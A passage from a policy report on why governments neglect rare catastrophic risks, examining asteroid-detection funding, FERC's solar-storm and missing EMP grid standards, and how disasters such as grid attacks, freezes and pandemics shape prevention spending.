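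Mainzer told a House hearing in May 2025 that the telescope would bring the share to 90 percent within 10 to 12 years of deployment, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025). If it launches on time, NASA will meet the 2005 goal between about 2038 and 2040, nearly two decades late.

### Is the telescope worth the money?

A cost-benefit analysis compares what a measure costs with the value of the harm it is likely to prevent. The rough example below shows how the calculation works and which assumptions most affect the result.

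Suppose an asteroid at least 140 meters wide hits Earth once every 20,000 years on average, and one at least 1 kilometer wide hits once every 500,000 years. NASA's counts imply that about 55 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second are still undiscovered. Suppose also that the smaller kind kills everyone within 45 kilometers. Earth has about 16 people per square kilometer, oceans included, so the average death toll would be about 100,000. For the larger kind, suppose an impact kills a tenth of humanity, mostly through crop failures.

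| Size of undiscovered asteroid | Chance of impact in a year | Deaths if it hits | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 meters to 1 kilometer | 1 in 36,000 | 100,000 | about 3 |
| Over 1 kilometer | 1 in 9 million | 800 million | about 87 |

The average is about 90 deaths a year. A NASA study team estimated that completing the 140-meter catalog would remove 99 percent of the risk from undetected asteroids. In 2022, NASA estimated that ground telescopes alone would need about 30 more years to complete it. The new telescope would cut this to about 10. If the risk falls steadily to almost nothing in both cases, the telescope would save about 900 lives on average, equal to ten years of today's risk. At $10 million per life, close to the value US agencies use, the benefit is $9 billion. The telescope costs $1.3 billion including launch, so the benefit is about seven times the cost.

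The example leaves out damage to property, the cost of operating the telescope and the cost of deflecting an asteroid. It also treats benefits in later years as equal to benefits now, and assumes people could always deflect a dangerous asteroid or get out of its way. The result depends most on the 50 or so large asteroids that NASA thinks are still missing. Leaving them out reduces the benefit to about $300 million, which is less than the telescope costs. Some of them may be in unusual orbits that make them hard to find. The National Research Council pointed to an asteroid 2 to 3 kilometers across that orbits the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets and that astronomers discovered only in 2009.

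The answer also depends on whose lives the government counts. If it counts only Americans, who are about 4 percent of the world's people, the benefit is about $360 million, or 28 cents for each dollar spent.

### The wider case for prevention

The philosophers Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other catastrophes, including AI disasters, may pass the test even when a government counts only its own citizens. Some earlier arguments relied on the value of all the people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think most voters would reject the sacrifices those arguments demand, so they rely on the interests of people alive now.

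Most of the estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk stays constant. A global catastrophe here means one that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world's population will stay below 9 billion for the next decade. An average American's chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in that time is therefore about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

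If that is right, cutting the 1 percent risk by a thousandth would save about 3,400 American lives on average, worth $34 billion at $10 million each. If the true risk were a hundred times lower, the same proportional cut would still be worth $340 million.

However, the input estimates are much less reliable than those for asteroids. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, but a global catastrophe of the kind Shulman and Thornley describe has never happened, so they have to rely on near misses, trends and expert judgment. They call the AI estimates the most speculative and acknowledge that the risk may be lower this decade than in later ones. The effect of a given measure is also much harder to estimate. NASA can estimate how many asteroids a telescope will find, but nobody can say with similar confidence how much a rule on AI testing would lower the chance of a disaster.

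### Why the ratio did not bring money

A favorable worldwide ratio of benefits to costs gives Congress only a weak reason to pay for asteroid detection, because most of the people protected are not American voters. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, identifies this mismatch as one reason governments neglect global dangers. Livermore adds that many of the people at risk have not been born, and that people tend to ignore very small probabilities even when they add up over time. A one-in-a-million chance each year becomes about a 5 percent chance over 50,000 years, a period far longer than any budget covers.

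The way Congress funds NASA matters at least as much. The whole telescope costs about $4 per American, so its cost to the public is diffuse, but within NASA's science budget the cost is concentrated. When the total is fixed, money for NEO Surveyor comes out of some other mission, which has its own scientists, contractors and members of Congress. In 2022, the telescope lost money to overruns elsewhere. Asteroid detection belongs among the measures with no losers, where Wilson's table puts it, only as long as someone finds new money for it.

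Public support didn't solve this problem. In a 2023 Pew survey cited at the House hearing, 60 percent of Americans called watching for dangerous asteroids a top priority for NASA, a larger share than for any other activity. But politicians face almost no penalty whether they support the search or neglect it.

### Why official reviews miss inaction

The federal government already does a lot of cost-benefit analysis, but mostly of rules that agencies have chosen to write. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs checks an agency's analysis when it reviews a major rule, so it has nothing to check if the agency never drafts one. The office wouldn't review a telescope either, because funding one is a spending decision rather than a rule.

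Courts also do little to check inaction. They can strike down rules, and they can order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed, but the burden of proof for delay is so high that Livermore calls the power to order action nearly a dead letter. An official who does nothing about a rare danger therefore faces much less scrutiny than one who proposes a remedy.

This would matter little if agency heads always sought larger budgets, as the economist William Niskanen argued, because reviewers would then only need to weed out bad proposals. Livermore doubts that agency heads do this, because officials' salaries do not rise with their budgets as executives' pay may rise with profits, and new powers bring lawsuits and hostile hearings. NASA's record gives him some support. The agency had a legal order to expand its search and for years asked for almost no money to do so, though it may have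 preferred to spend its budget on other missions.

Under President George W. Bush, the White House office sent about a dozen public "prompt letters" urging agencies to take up neglected problems. One encouraged the Food and Drug Administration to require labels for trans fats. Livermore proposes a similar review for catastrophic risks, in which the office would look for worthwhile measures that no agency has started and could recommend spending as well as rules. The office would need extra staff for this, since he considers it overstretched already. For a project like NEO Surveyor, it could only recommend funding, and the appropriations committees in Congress would still have to find the money.

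## A responsible agency: the power grid

NASA was legally required to search for asteroids and had the staff to do it, but it lacked the money for years and faced no penalty for missing the deadline. An agency can be formally responsible for a problem without having the means to solve it or being held to account if it doesn't. The power grid allows a closer test of how much a responsible agency matters, because two of the hazards to it, solar storms and high-altitude nuclear explosions, can damage transformers in much the same way. Power companies have had to follow federal rules on solar storms since the mid-2010s, but no such rule covers the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion.

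### What makes an agency responsible

A responsible agency has the legal power to carry out a policy, a budget for it, and staff who understand it, and it takes the blame if the policy fails. Before a disaster, it is hard to tell whether an agency would be blamed, but one sign is whether people outside the agency know which office to call.

A coordinator gets other bodies to work together but can't make them act. For example, the White House science office led the writing of a national plan for space weather in 2015, but other departments had to carry it out. An adviser can only make recommendations. In 2000 Congress created the EMP Commission, a group of nine experts, to assess the threat from an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), the burst of energy that a nuclear explosion gives off. But no law required any particular agency to act on the commission's recommendations, as GAO's *Critical Infrastructure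 Protection* (2016) points out.

### How a grid rule is made

Private companies own about 85 percent of the country's critical electrical infrastructure, so the federal government protects it mostly through rules for the owners. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is an independent agency with up to five commissioners. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a nonprofit that writes technical standards with the industry. Congress created this system in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act, two years after a huge blackout in the Northeast.

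FERC, on its own initiative or after a complaint, can order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter. A drafting team, mainly of industry engineers, writes the text, and power companies cast most of the votes on it. NERC's board then adopts the standard and sends it to FERC, which can approve it or send it back but can't rewrite it. Once FERC approves a standard, either body can enforce it, with fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

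FERC therefore chooses the subject and the deadline, while the industry has a large say in how strict the rule is. FERC has used this process for cold weather and for attacks on substations, and is now using it for large computing facilities. NERC has until December 31, 2026 to submit standards for these facilities, according to FERC's *Summaries July 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026).

FERC passes the four tests fairly well. Section 215 gives it its authority, fees on the companies it regulates cover its budget, and it employs reliability engineers. Congress would certainly question the commissioners after a long blackout.

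### Solar storms: from order to standard

A solar storm disturbs Earth's magnetic field, which creates an electric field along the ground. A field of 8 volts per kilometer puts 800 volts between the ends of a 100-kilometer power line, and that drives a slowly changing current through the grounded transformers there. Transformers work on alternating current, and for half of each cycle the extra current saturates their iron cores, which means the cores can't hold any more magnetism. The transformers may overheat. They also draw more reactive power, which the grid needs to hold up its voltage, so the voltage can collapse over a wide area. In March 1989 a storm brought down Quebec's grid in 92 seconds and left 6 million customers without power for up to nine hours.

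In May 2013 FERC issued Order 779, *Reliability Standards for Geomagnetic Disturbances*, which required NERC to write two standards. The operating standard would make companies adopt procedures for getting through a geomagnetic storm. The planning standard would make them assess whether the grid could withstand a "benchmark" storm and fix the weaknesses they found.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2013 | FERC orders both standards |
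| November 2013 | NERC submits the operating standard |
| June 2014 | FERC approves the operating standard |
| January 2015 | NERC submits the planning standard |
| September 2016 | FERC approves the planning standard and orders changes |
| November 2018 | FERC approves a second version and orders more changes |
| March 2020 | FERC approves the fourth version, now in force |

NERC (2013) submitted the operating standard a week after its board approved it and more than two months before the deadline. It submitted the planning standard on January 21, 2015 (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Transmission GMD Reliability Standard*, 2016), one day before the deadline. FERC then took 20 months to approve it. Commissioner Cheryl LaFleur said the 2016 rule balanced the need to act against science that was "still evolving" (Power Magazine). In its 2018 rule, FERC refused to wait for more research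 and gave NERC 12 months to submit another version.

### What power companies must do

The current planning standard, NERC's *Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*, applies to companies that own or plan for large transformers on lines above 200 kilovolts. At least once every five years, planners must model how the grid would perform in the benchmark storm. If the model shows a voltage collapse or a cascade of failures, they have a year to write a corrective plan. They then have two years to make changes that need no hardware and four years to install new equipment. If they need more time, they must ask NERC or a regional enforcement body. Owners must also check for overheating in any transformer that would carry at least 75 amperes per phase in that storm.

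This timetable is slow. The first version gave companies until January 2022 to begin complying with the assessment requirement. With another year for the plan and four more for equipment, the last deadline would fall in January 2027, more than 13 years after FERC's order.

The benchmark is a storm that the industry expects about once in 100 years. Planners calculate the strongest electric field in their own area with a short formula:

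E = 8 × α × β volts per kilometer

The factor α adjusts for distance from the magnetic pole. It is 1 at a geomagnetic latitude of 60 degrees or more and falls to 0.1 at 40 degrees or less. The factor β adjusts for how well the ground conducts electricity. At 50 degrees, roughly New York City's geomagnetic latitude, α is 0.3. With a β of 0.81, one of the values in the standard, the field would be 8 × 0.3 × 0.81, or about 1.9 volts per kilometer.

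The choice of 8 volts per kilometer matters because FERC had said that companies shouldn't have to assess anything worse than the benchmark. The drafting team considered a range of 3 to 8. Its upper estimate for a 100-year storm was 5.77, according to a note in FERC's *Reliability Standard for Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2017). Although 8 is above that estimate, it may not be cautious, because the team had averaged the field over large areas, which can hide stronger local peaks. FERC ordered a correction, and NERC added a second storm with a local peak of 12 volts per kilometer.

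Critics still consider the standard too weak. Resilient Societies (2017), a group that campaigns for grid protection, predicted that almost no US utility would have to buy protective equipment. It had asked FERC to multiply the benchmark by a safety factor of two to four, but FERC declined, calling such a factor arbitrary. Other campaigners object that the benchmark leaves out a 1921 storm, which they say produced 20 volts per kilometer.

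The solar storm standard is in effect, possibly in a weakened form. It gives companies a lot of leeway. They may pass the test by cutting power to some customers during the storm. FERC said in 2013 that plans could not rely on operating procedures and training alone, but the standard lists operating procedures among the acceptable fixes and doesn't require a plan to include new equipment.

### The nuclear pulse: reports, bills and orders

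A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces three kinds of pulse. The first, E1, arrives almost instantly and can destroy electronics. E2 resembles lightning, and existing lightning protection can probably deal with it. E3 is slower and affects long power lines much as a solar storm does. Measures against solar storms might therefore help with E3, but they would not protect the grid's control electronics from E1.

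The EMP Commission published its main report on civilian infrastructure in 2008 but did not number its recommendations. GAO counted more than 90, and Secure the Grid Coalition (2018), a campaign group, put the number above 100.

Some members of Congress tried to turn this advice into law. The GRID Act would have let FERC order protective measures without waiting for NERC to draft a standard. The House passed it in 2010, but the full Senate never voted on it. Representative Trent Franks introduced the SHIELD Act in 2011 and again in 2013. It would have required standards to protect the grid from solar storms and nuclear pulses, but it never got out of committee.

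In November 2015 the House passed a milder bill, the Critical Infrastructure Protection Act, which put no obligations on power companies. It told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to include the pulse in its planning, do research, inform infrastructure owners, and recommend a strategy. Its main provisions became law in December 2016 as part of the annual defense act. Congress had already adopted part of the GRID Act's approach in a highway law in December 2015. That provision let the energy secretary, rather than FERC, issue emergency orders to protect the grid once the president declares an emergency, but it too created no new standing duties for power companies.

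In March 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13865, which divided work on electromagnetic pulses among several departments and had the national security adviser coordinate it. Congress put similar duties into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. The order and the act called for assessments, tests and plans, but neither required power companies to protect anything.

### Did agencies carry out the commission's advice?

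Campaigners have often said that the government carried out none of the commission's major recommendations. GAO checked part of this claim in 2016 by comparing seven recommendations on the grid with what DHS and the Department of Energy had done by late 2015.

| Recommendation | GAO's finding | What the departments had done |
|---|---|---|
| Study how infrastructure systems depend on each other | Some action | 17 reports on electromagnetic threats, one of them on this subject |
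| Protect control systems from a pulse | Some action | Guidelines that no agency had widely adopted |
| Make clear who responds to an attack | Some action | A space weather plan that did not fully cover pulse attacks, and an unfinished plan for long blackouts |
| Settle liability and funding with regulators and industry | None | – |
| Monitor the state of the grid and set testing standards | None | – |
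| Be able to control the grid in an attack and restore it quickly | None | – |
| Work with industry on 15 further measures | Some action | Steps on 5 of the 15 |

The departments fully carried out none of the seven recommendations, so the campaigners are right about these if only complete action counts. The departments did make progress on four. Counting the 15 measures separately gives 8 out of 21.

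Even the partial credit is generous. GAO noted that neither department reported doing any of this in response to the commission, so some matches may be coincidence. One match was a 2013 industry exercise that rehearsed physical attacks and cyberattacks, but not electromagnetic ones. Another was a prototype spare transformer that crews could move and install quickly. The prototype ran for two and a half years, and DHS reported no plans to build more.

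The table also covers only a small part of the commission's report and leaves out FERC. GAO listed FERC's work on solar storms separately, among the main federal actions on electromagnetic risk.

### Nobody in charge at Homeland Security

GAO's auditors had trouble finding anyone at DHS who was responsible for the problem. Several offices had worked on it, but none had the lead. Officials in the infrastructure protection directorate struggled to describe their own role. Someone outside the department eventually told the auditors about a DHS official working on pulse protection for communications, and several other DHS offices didn't know about that work. Energy Department officials didn't know whom at DHS to ask for its research reports. Industry representatives didn't know whom to contact at DHS either, but said that FERC and the Energy Department had offices they could contact.

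DHS officials said they treated the pulse as a low priority because they disagreed about how likely an attack was and expected other agencies to be involved in the response. They described a pulse attack as an act of war and therefore a matter for the Defense Department. But the government's infrastructure plan made DHS and the Energy Department responsible for protecting and restoring the grid.

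The search for the most important parts of the grid went similarly. In 2013 FERC's staff modeled which substations could cause widespread outages if they failed. DHS cited this study as a reason not to do its own, although neither DHS nor the Energy Department had taken part in it. Energy Department officials thought the study had missed an important factor, the ability of some power plants to restart without outside electricity.

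DHS therefore failed the blame test, because it expected others to take the lead and had no team clearly in charge. It also had no authority to set reliability standards for power companies, though it had money for research and spent some of it. GAO recommended that the department assign clear roles, and DHS agreed.

### Other explanations

Power companies also objected to the solar-storm rule, so industry opposition alone doesn't explain the difference. FERC received 62 comments on its 2012 proposal. Trade associations said there was no strong scientific consensus to base a standard on. The association of state utility regulators said FERC had not shown enough evidence on costs and benefits.

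FERC answered that section 215 allowed it to order a standard without a consensus or a particular showing on costs and benefits. It did make concessions, giving NERC six months instead of 90 days for the operating standard and 18 months instead of six for the planning standard, and not requiring any specific technology. It later assured companies that they could recover reasonable compliance costs, in practice through electricity rates. The objections slowed and probably softened the rule, but FERC could go ahead without the companies' consent, while supporters of the GRID Act needed the Senate to pass their bill.

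The cost of the rules is a more serious rival explanation. If Resilient Societies was right that hardly any utility would have to buy equipment, the solar-storm rule may have survived because it was cheap. Protecting against E1 would mean shielding electronics across a grid with more than 24,000 substations. FERC might have met much stronger resistance to a rule requiring that, and we can't tell from the comparison whether FERC would have prevailed.

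The wording of the proposals may also have mattered. FERC named NERC in its order and set deadlines, while the commission, in several of its recommendations, only asked DHS to act "as early as practicable" or "as early as possible".

### The scientific dispute

Scientists also disagree about the nuclear pulse. In *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats*, a report for Congress, Humphreys (2022) found that experts broadly agreed that a pulse could endanger the grid but disagreed about the size of the risk and about whether large-scale protection was necessary or feasible. American and Soviet tests around 1960 suggested that a pulse could damage equipment hundreds of miles away, but a 1963 treaty banned further tests in the atmosphere and in space. Researchers have since relied on theory, laboratory work and solar storms, and are still developing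 their models of E1.

In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund, concluded that an electromagnetic pulse could black out a region but would probably damage few large transformers. A military officer published a rebuttal within months. The industry has a financial interest in a low estimate of the damage, and many of the strongest warnings come from people who have long campaigned for protection.

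Regulators would also have to decide which weapon to plan for. According to Defense Department figures in Humphreys's report, the peak E1 field is 18 kilovolts per meter for a 10-kiloton weapon and 57 for a 1,000-kiloton one. A weapon 100 times as powerful produces a field only about three times as strong, so even a country with small weapons could pose a threat. But no one can use past measurements to estimate how often an enemy will attack, the way scientists do for solar storms.

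FERC acted on solar storms while experts still disagreed about how much damage a severe one would do. Studies for Oak Ridge National Laboratory warned that a severe storm could permanently damage many transformers. NERC's task force thought a voltage collapse was more likely, which would do less lasting harm. FERC said a rule was justified even if the milder forecast was right, because both forecasts included a widespread blackout.

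The same reasoning could support at least an assessment of the nuclear pulse, since the industry's own institute expects a regional blackout. The scientific dispute is a good reason not to order expensive equipment everywhere, but a weaker reason to have no rule at all. The lack of any estimate of an attack's likelihood probably matters more, because it leaves a regulator with no obvious threshold to set.

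### Does an agency cause adoption?

FERC had the same legal powers over both hazards. Section 215 is meant to prevent grid failures after "a sudden disturbance", which could plausibly include a nuclear pulse. But when commenters raised the pulse in 2013, FERC said it was outside the scope of its rule.

Campaigners tried again on March 9, 2026. In their *Complaint and Petition* (2026), the Center for Security Policy and the Secure the Grid Coalition asked FERC to make companies assess their equipment against an electric field of 85 volts per kilometer, more than ten times the benchmark for solar storms, and to let the companies recover the cost of protection. The two groups said that a one-time investment of about $4 billion would protect the grid and prevent $10 billion a year in damage from ordinary solar activity.

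If those figures were right, the investment would pay for itself in about five months. Power companies might still not invest, because their customers would bear much of the damage. The figures come from campaigners and the studies they chose, so a regulator would need to check them before ordering anything.

NERC asked FERC to reject the complaint and said its existing standards were sufficient, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Pushes Back on GIC Complaint* (2026). FERC denied the complaint by the end of August. In a statement published by FERC (2026), a commissioner who agreed with the denial said the standards cover natural, solar-induced storms and encouraged the industry to keep improving the standards.

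The solar-storm rules are in routine use. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, planned a training session for April 2026 and a request for company data in the second quarter, according to its *TPL-007-4* (2026). The Energy Department published recommended benchmarks for the pulse in January 2021, but no reliability standard requires companies to use them. The 2021 infrastructure law lets some programs pay for research on the pulse, though Humphreys notes that the amount depends on how agencies divide the money.

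FERC got its general power over reliability eight years before its order on solar storms, so the solar-storm campaign did not create that power. The power probably helped the rule pass, because FERC could overrule objections that might have stopped a bill in Congress. But Congress gave FERC this power only after a major blackout, so public alarm may have led to both the power and FERC's later rules. FERC could also cite Quebec's blackout as a real example.

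The pulse case suggests that assigning tasks is not enough. The 2019 order gave several departments clearer duties but no new power to make companies act, and seven years later there is still no binding rule. FERC has had much of the necessary power throughout but has not used it. With only two hazards to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the agencies rather than from cost or doubts about the threat.

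Some supporters of protection have turned to the states. Three New Hampshire legislators from both parties wrote to FERC in support of the complaint (Mattson, Thomas and McGhee, 2026) and sponsored a bill to start protecting their state's grid. State regulators already oversee local power lines and the rates customers pay, so a state could require its utilities to protect their equipment. But New Hampshire shares a grid with the rest of New England, and protecting only its own equipment might not prevent a blackout if the surrounding system collapsed.

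## Public attention: before and after disasters

Disasters often lead to new laws, but a bigger disaster doesn't reliably lead to a bigger response. Congress gave FERC its power over grid reliability two years after the 2003 blackout, which fits a common view that governments act on a danger only once it has hurt someone. In 2013 gunmen damaged a California substation without causing a blackout, and FERC approved a binding security rule 19 months later. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, but Congress left most of the government's main plan for the next pandemic unfunded.

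### Salience, focusing events and policy windows

Salience is how much attention the public and politicians give a problem at a given time. Researchers often measure it by counting news stories or speeches in Congress. A policy window is the short period when a problem, a ready solution and political willingness coincide. The idea comes from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon.

Worsening statistics can open a policy window, and so can a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that draws attention to a problem. Kingdon used the term loosely, to include a symbol that catches on or a politician's personal experience. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower definition by the political scientist Thomas Birkland. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must do harm or show that harm is possible. The harm must fall on a particular place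 or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at about the same time. Birkland calls this a "potential" focusing event because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will get.

In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) describes how supporters of a measure present a disaster as proof that existing policy failed and hurry to offer their remedy, while opponents try to slow the debate until people start thinking about the costs. Birkland thinks such an event can break a deadlock or speed up a change already under way, but can't produce a new policy by itself.

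People can pay attention to a harm without supporting a particular remedy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also get much attention but seldom change the law, because each side uses the attention to promote its own explanation of the cause.

### How voters respond to disaster spending

Politicians might keep working on prevention after public attention fades if voters rewarded them for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this by combining results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They separated relief, which is spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, which is spending before one, such as flood control.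 From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra added up each county's spending over the three years before an election and estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with it. They allowed for disaster damage, the party's previous result in the county, lasting differences between counties, and national swings. A few counties received far more money than the rest, so they used the logarithm of spending per person. For relief, the result was:

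gain in percentage points = 0.454 × [ln(new relief + 1) − ln(old relief + 1)]

Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 points, which works out to about $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The only relief that voters rewarded was direct payments. Relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, gained no votes either. So voters may care more about whether they receive the money than about whether it comes before or after a disaster. The data can't settle this, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals.

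The study also estimated that spending 1 percent more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so about $6.7 million of extra spending prevented $49 million in damage, or $7.37 per dollar spent. Including savings in later cycles, adjusted for interest and for defenses wearing out, brings the total to about $15 per dollar.

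The $15 figure is rough, since the study's standard error implies a 95 percent range of about $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, and the next project might save less because governments tend to do the most urgent ones first. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15 from expert estimates. All these figures are for natural disasters, which happen often enough to measure, and they don't show the return on preventing a pandemic.

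### Are voters really shortsighted?

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters are shortsighted about disasters. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, showed that fully rational voters could behave the same way. In their mathematical model, voters don't know politicians' motives, but politicians do. A mayor who spends heavily on flood walls, for example, might want to protect the town or to enrich a friendly contractor. Voters in the model know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they reelect incumbents at very high rates and would punish those who spent more. The model shows only that this explanation is possible.

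Surveys suggest that voters favor prevention more than their votes imply. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. When asked which kind of spending should come first, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Most Republicans and most Trump voters also chose prevention.

The respondents then rated hypothetical governors running for reelection. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief, and others had declined to. Spending more on prevention raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief. Respondents saw the risk of corruption as only a fair-to-good reason to favor relief, which is weak evidence against Gailmard and Patty's explanation.

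People may answer a survey more generously than they vote, so Gilens and his co-authors also looked at ballot measures. They found 11 measures on disaster prevention that state legislatures put to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of all measures put to voters this way in a similar period. One more defeat would have put the approval rate for prevention measures below that average.

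One of the measures, which won 64 percent of the vote in 2006, let California borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. Its supporters' ballot argument cited Hurricane Katrina, which had struck the year before. Voters may therefore have been responding as much to a recent disaster as to any lasting preference for prevention.

The surveys and the election study can both be right. Gilens and his colleagues told people exactly what each governor had done, whereas real voters seldom hear about a flood that was prevented. In *Make It Rain?*, Gasper and Reeves studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished incumbents for severe weather damage but responded far more strongly to what officials did about it. Voters can see an official's response to a storm much more easily than work done years earlier.

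Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. According to the 2035 Initiative, legislators respond to what they think voters prefer but are still more willing to pay for relief than for prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, says officials are unlikely to face a backlash if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it, and they explain why it is needed. Those conditions are hard to meet, especially support from both parties.

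### Freezing weather and gunfire

The power grid offers a useful comparison, because FERC had the same legal powers in each of these cases.

| Event | Immediate harm | What followed | Binding standard approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas freeze, February 2011 | Blackouts for about 3.2 million customers | Recommendations and a voluntary guideline | None |
| Metcalf attack, April 2013 | 17 damaged transformers, no blackout | FERC order in March 2014 | November 2014 |
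| Cold snap in the South, January 2018 | No widespread blackout | Federal inquiry in 2019 | August 2021 |
| Texas storm, February 2021 | Blackouts for over 4.5 million people | 28 recommendations in November 2021 | February 2023 |

After the 2011 freeze, staff from FERC and NERC recommended ways to protect power plants from cold. NERC published a guideline, but plant owners didn't have to follow it. Ten years later, many plants froze again. Some Texans lost power for up to four days, and at least 210 people died in the storm, according to FERC.

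Much of the damage was avoidable. FERC (2021) reported that 81 percent of the freeze-related failures happened at temperatures above the minimum the plants were supposed to withstand. Protecting four types of component could have cut the outages in Texas by 67 percent. FERC's chairman, Rich Glick, said the 2011 recommendations "were not acted on" (FERC).

The Metcalf attack did far less harm. On April 16, 2013, attackers cut communication cables near a substation outside San Jose and shot at its transformers, causing about $15 million in damage, but operators rerouted the power. Few people outside California paid attention until The Wall Street Journal described the attack in detail in February 2014. Several senators pressed FERC to act that month, and on March 7 FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard. NERC finished early.

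The standard requires owners to identify the substations whose loss could bring down a large part of the grid. An outside reviewer must check the list, and the owner must write a security plan for each site. The standard doesn't require particular defenses such as walls.

The timing suggests that publicity mattered, since FERC issued its order almost 11 months after the attack but only about a month after the newspaper story. But the security standard was also easier to adopt. FERC expected it to cover relatively few sites, whereas a cold-weather standard would affect power plants across the country. Many plant owners sell power in competitive markets and can't be sure of recovering the cost of upgrades. The inquiry into the 2021 storm recommended giving them a chance to recover those costs. It also asked Congress and the states to require gas producers to prepare for the cold, since frozen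 power plants were only part of the problem.

NERC began writing the first binding cold-weather standards before the 2021 storm, in response to the 2018 cold snap, which got much less attention. It filed them after the storm, and FERC approved them on August 24, 2021. Jones Day's *FERC Approves New Cold Weather Reliability Standards* (2021) notes that FERC and NERC could enforce the standards, unlike the earlier guidelines. The standards required plant owners to prepare for cold weather and share information about their plants' limits, and they took effect in April 2023 (JD Supra).

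The storm more clearly led to stronger rules. NERC filed a second set in October 2022, and FERC approved it in February 2023 while ordering further changes (*Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-3 and EOP-012-1*, 2023). The 2021 storm was the fourth time in a decade that cold weather had threatened the power supply, according to Utility Dive (2021). This fits research cited by DeLeo and colleagues, which found that repeated experience usually opens a window for policy change where a single event would not.

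A second attack on substations did more immediate harm to the public than Metcalf but had less effect on regulation. In December 2022, gunfire in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 customers without power, some for days. FERC told NERC to review the security standard, but NERC advised against extending it to more sites, and no broader rule followed.

### Anthrax, bird flu and COVID-19

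In the fall of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans and made 17 others ill. In January 2003, President Bush proposed Project BioShield, a program to buy medical defenses, and asked for almost $6 billion. That October, Congress set aside $5.6 billion for the next ten years. The Senate approved the bill setting out the program 99 to 0, and it became law in July 2004.

Funding didn't guarantee a product. The first large contract, worth $877.5 million, went to VaxGen, a small company, for 75 million doses of anthrax vaccine. The government canceled it in 2006 after the company missed a deadline. The BioShield law also let regulators authorize unapproved products in an emergency, a power they later used for the first COVID-19 vaccines.

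Congress approved the next large sum without an attack or outbreak in the United States. By late 2005 a strain of bird flu had killed about 60 people in Asia, and scientists feared it would start spreading easily between people. On November 1 President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, mostly for vaccines and drugs. Congress provided $3.8 billion in December and $2.3 billion the following June, together about 86 percent of the request.

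The bird flu scare doesn't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and he used it as an example of a danger people can see coming. It still got politicians' attention. DeLeo and colleagues compared the number of cases in several outbreaks with how often members of Congress mentioned the diseases. About eight more human cases of bird flu worldwide in a quarter were associated with roughly a third more mentions. For COVID-19, 1.7 million more cases were associated with about 70 percent more mentions.

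Both earlier requests were small next to the proposals that followed COVID-19. In January 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense proposed an Apollo Program for Biodefense. It would have spent $10 billion a year for ten years on technologies such as vaccines designed in advance for whole families of viruses. The commission thought the program could end the threat of pandemics by 2030.

The White House published its own American Pandemic Preparedness Plan that September, at a cost of $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. The largest share, $24.2 billion, was for vaccines. One goal was to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

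| Plan | Request | What Congress provided |
|---|---|---|
| Project BioShield | Almost $6 billion over ten years | $5.6 billion |
| 2005 pandemic flu plan | $7.1 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Apollo Program for Biodefense | $100 billion over ten years | No such program |
| 2021 preparedness plan | $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, including at least $15 billion right away | No funding for the plan as a whole |

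Some parts of the 2021 plan went ahead with other money. For example, in 2023 the Biden administration put about $5 billion of leftover COVID-19 funds into better coronavirus vaccines and treatments. But the administration never received the $15 billion down payment or the larger sum it requested in 2022 for its biodefense strategy.

### Why COVID-19 did not bring the money

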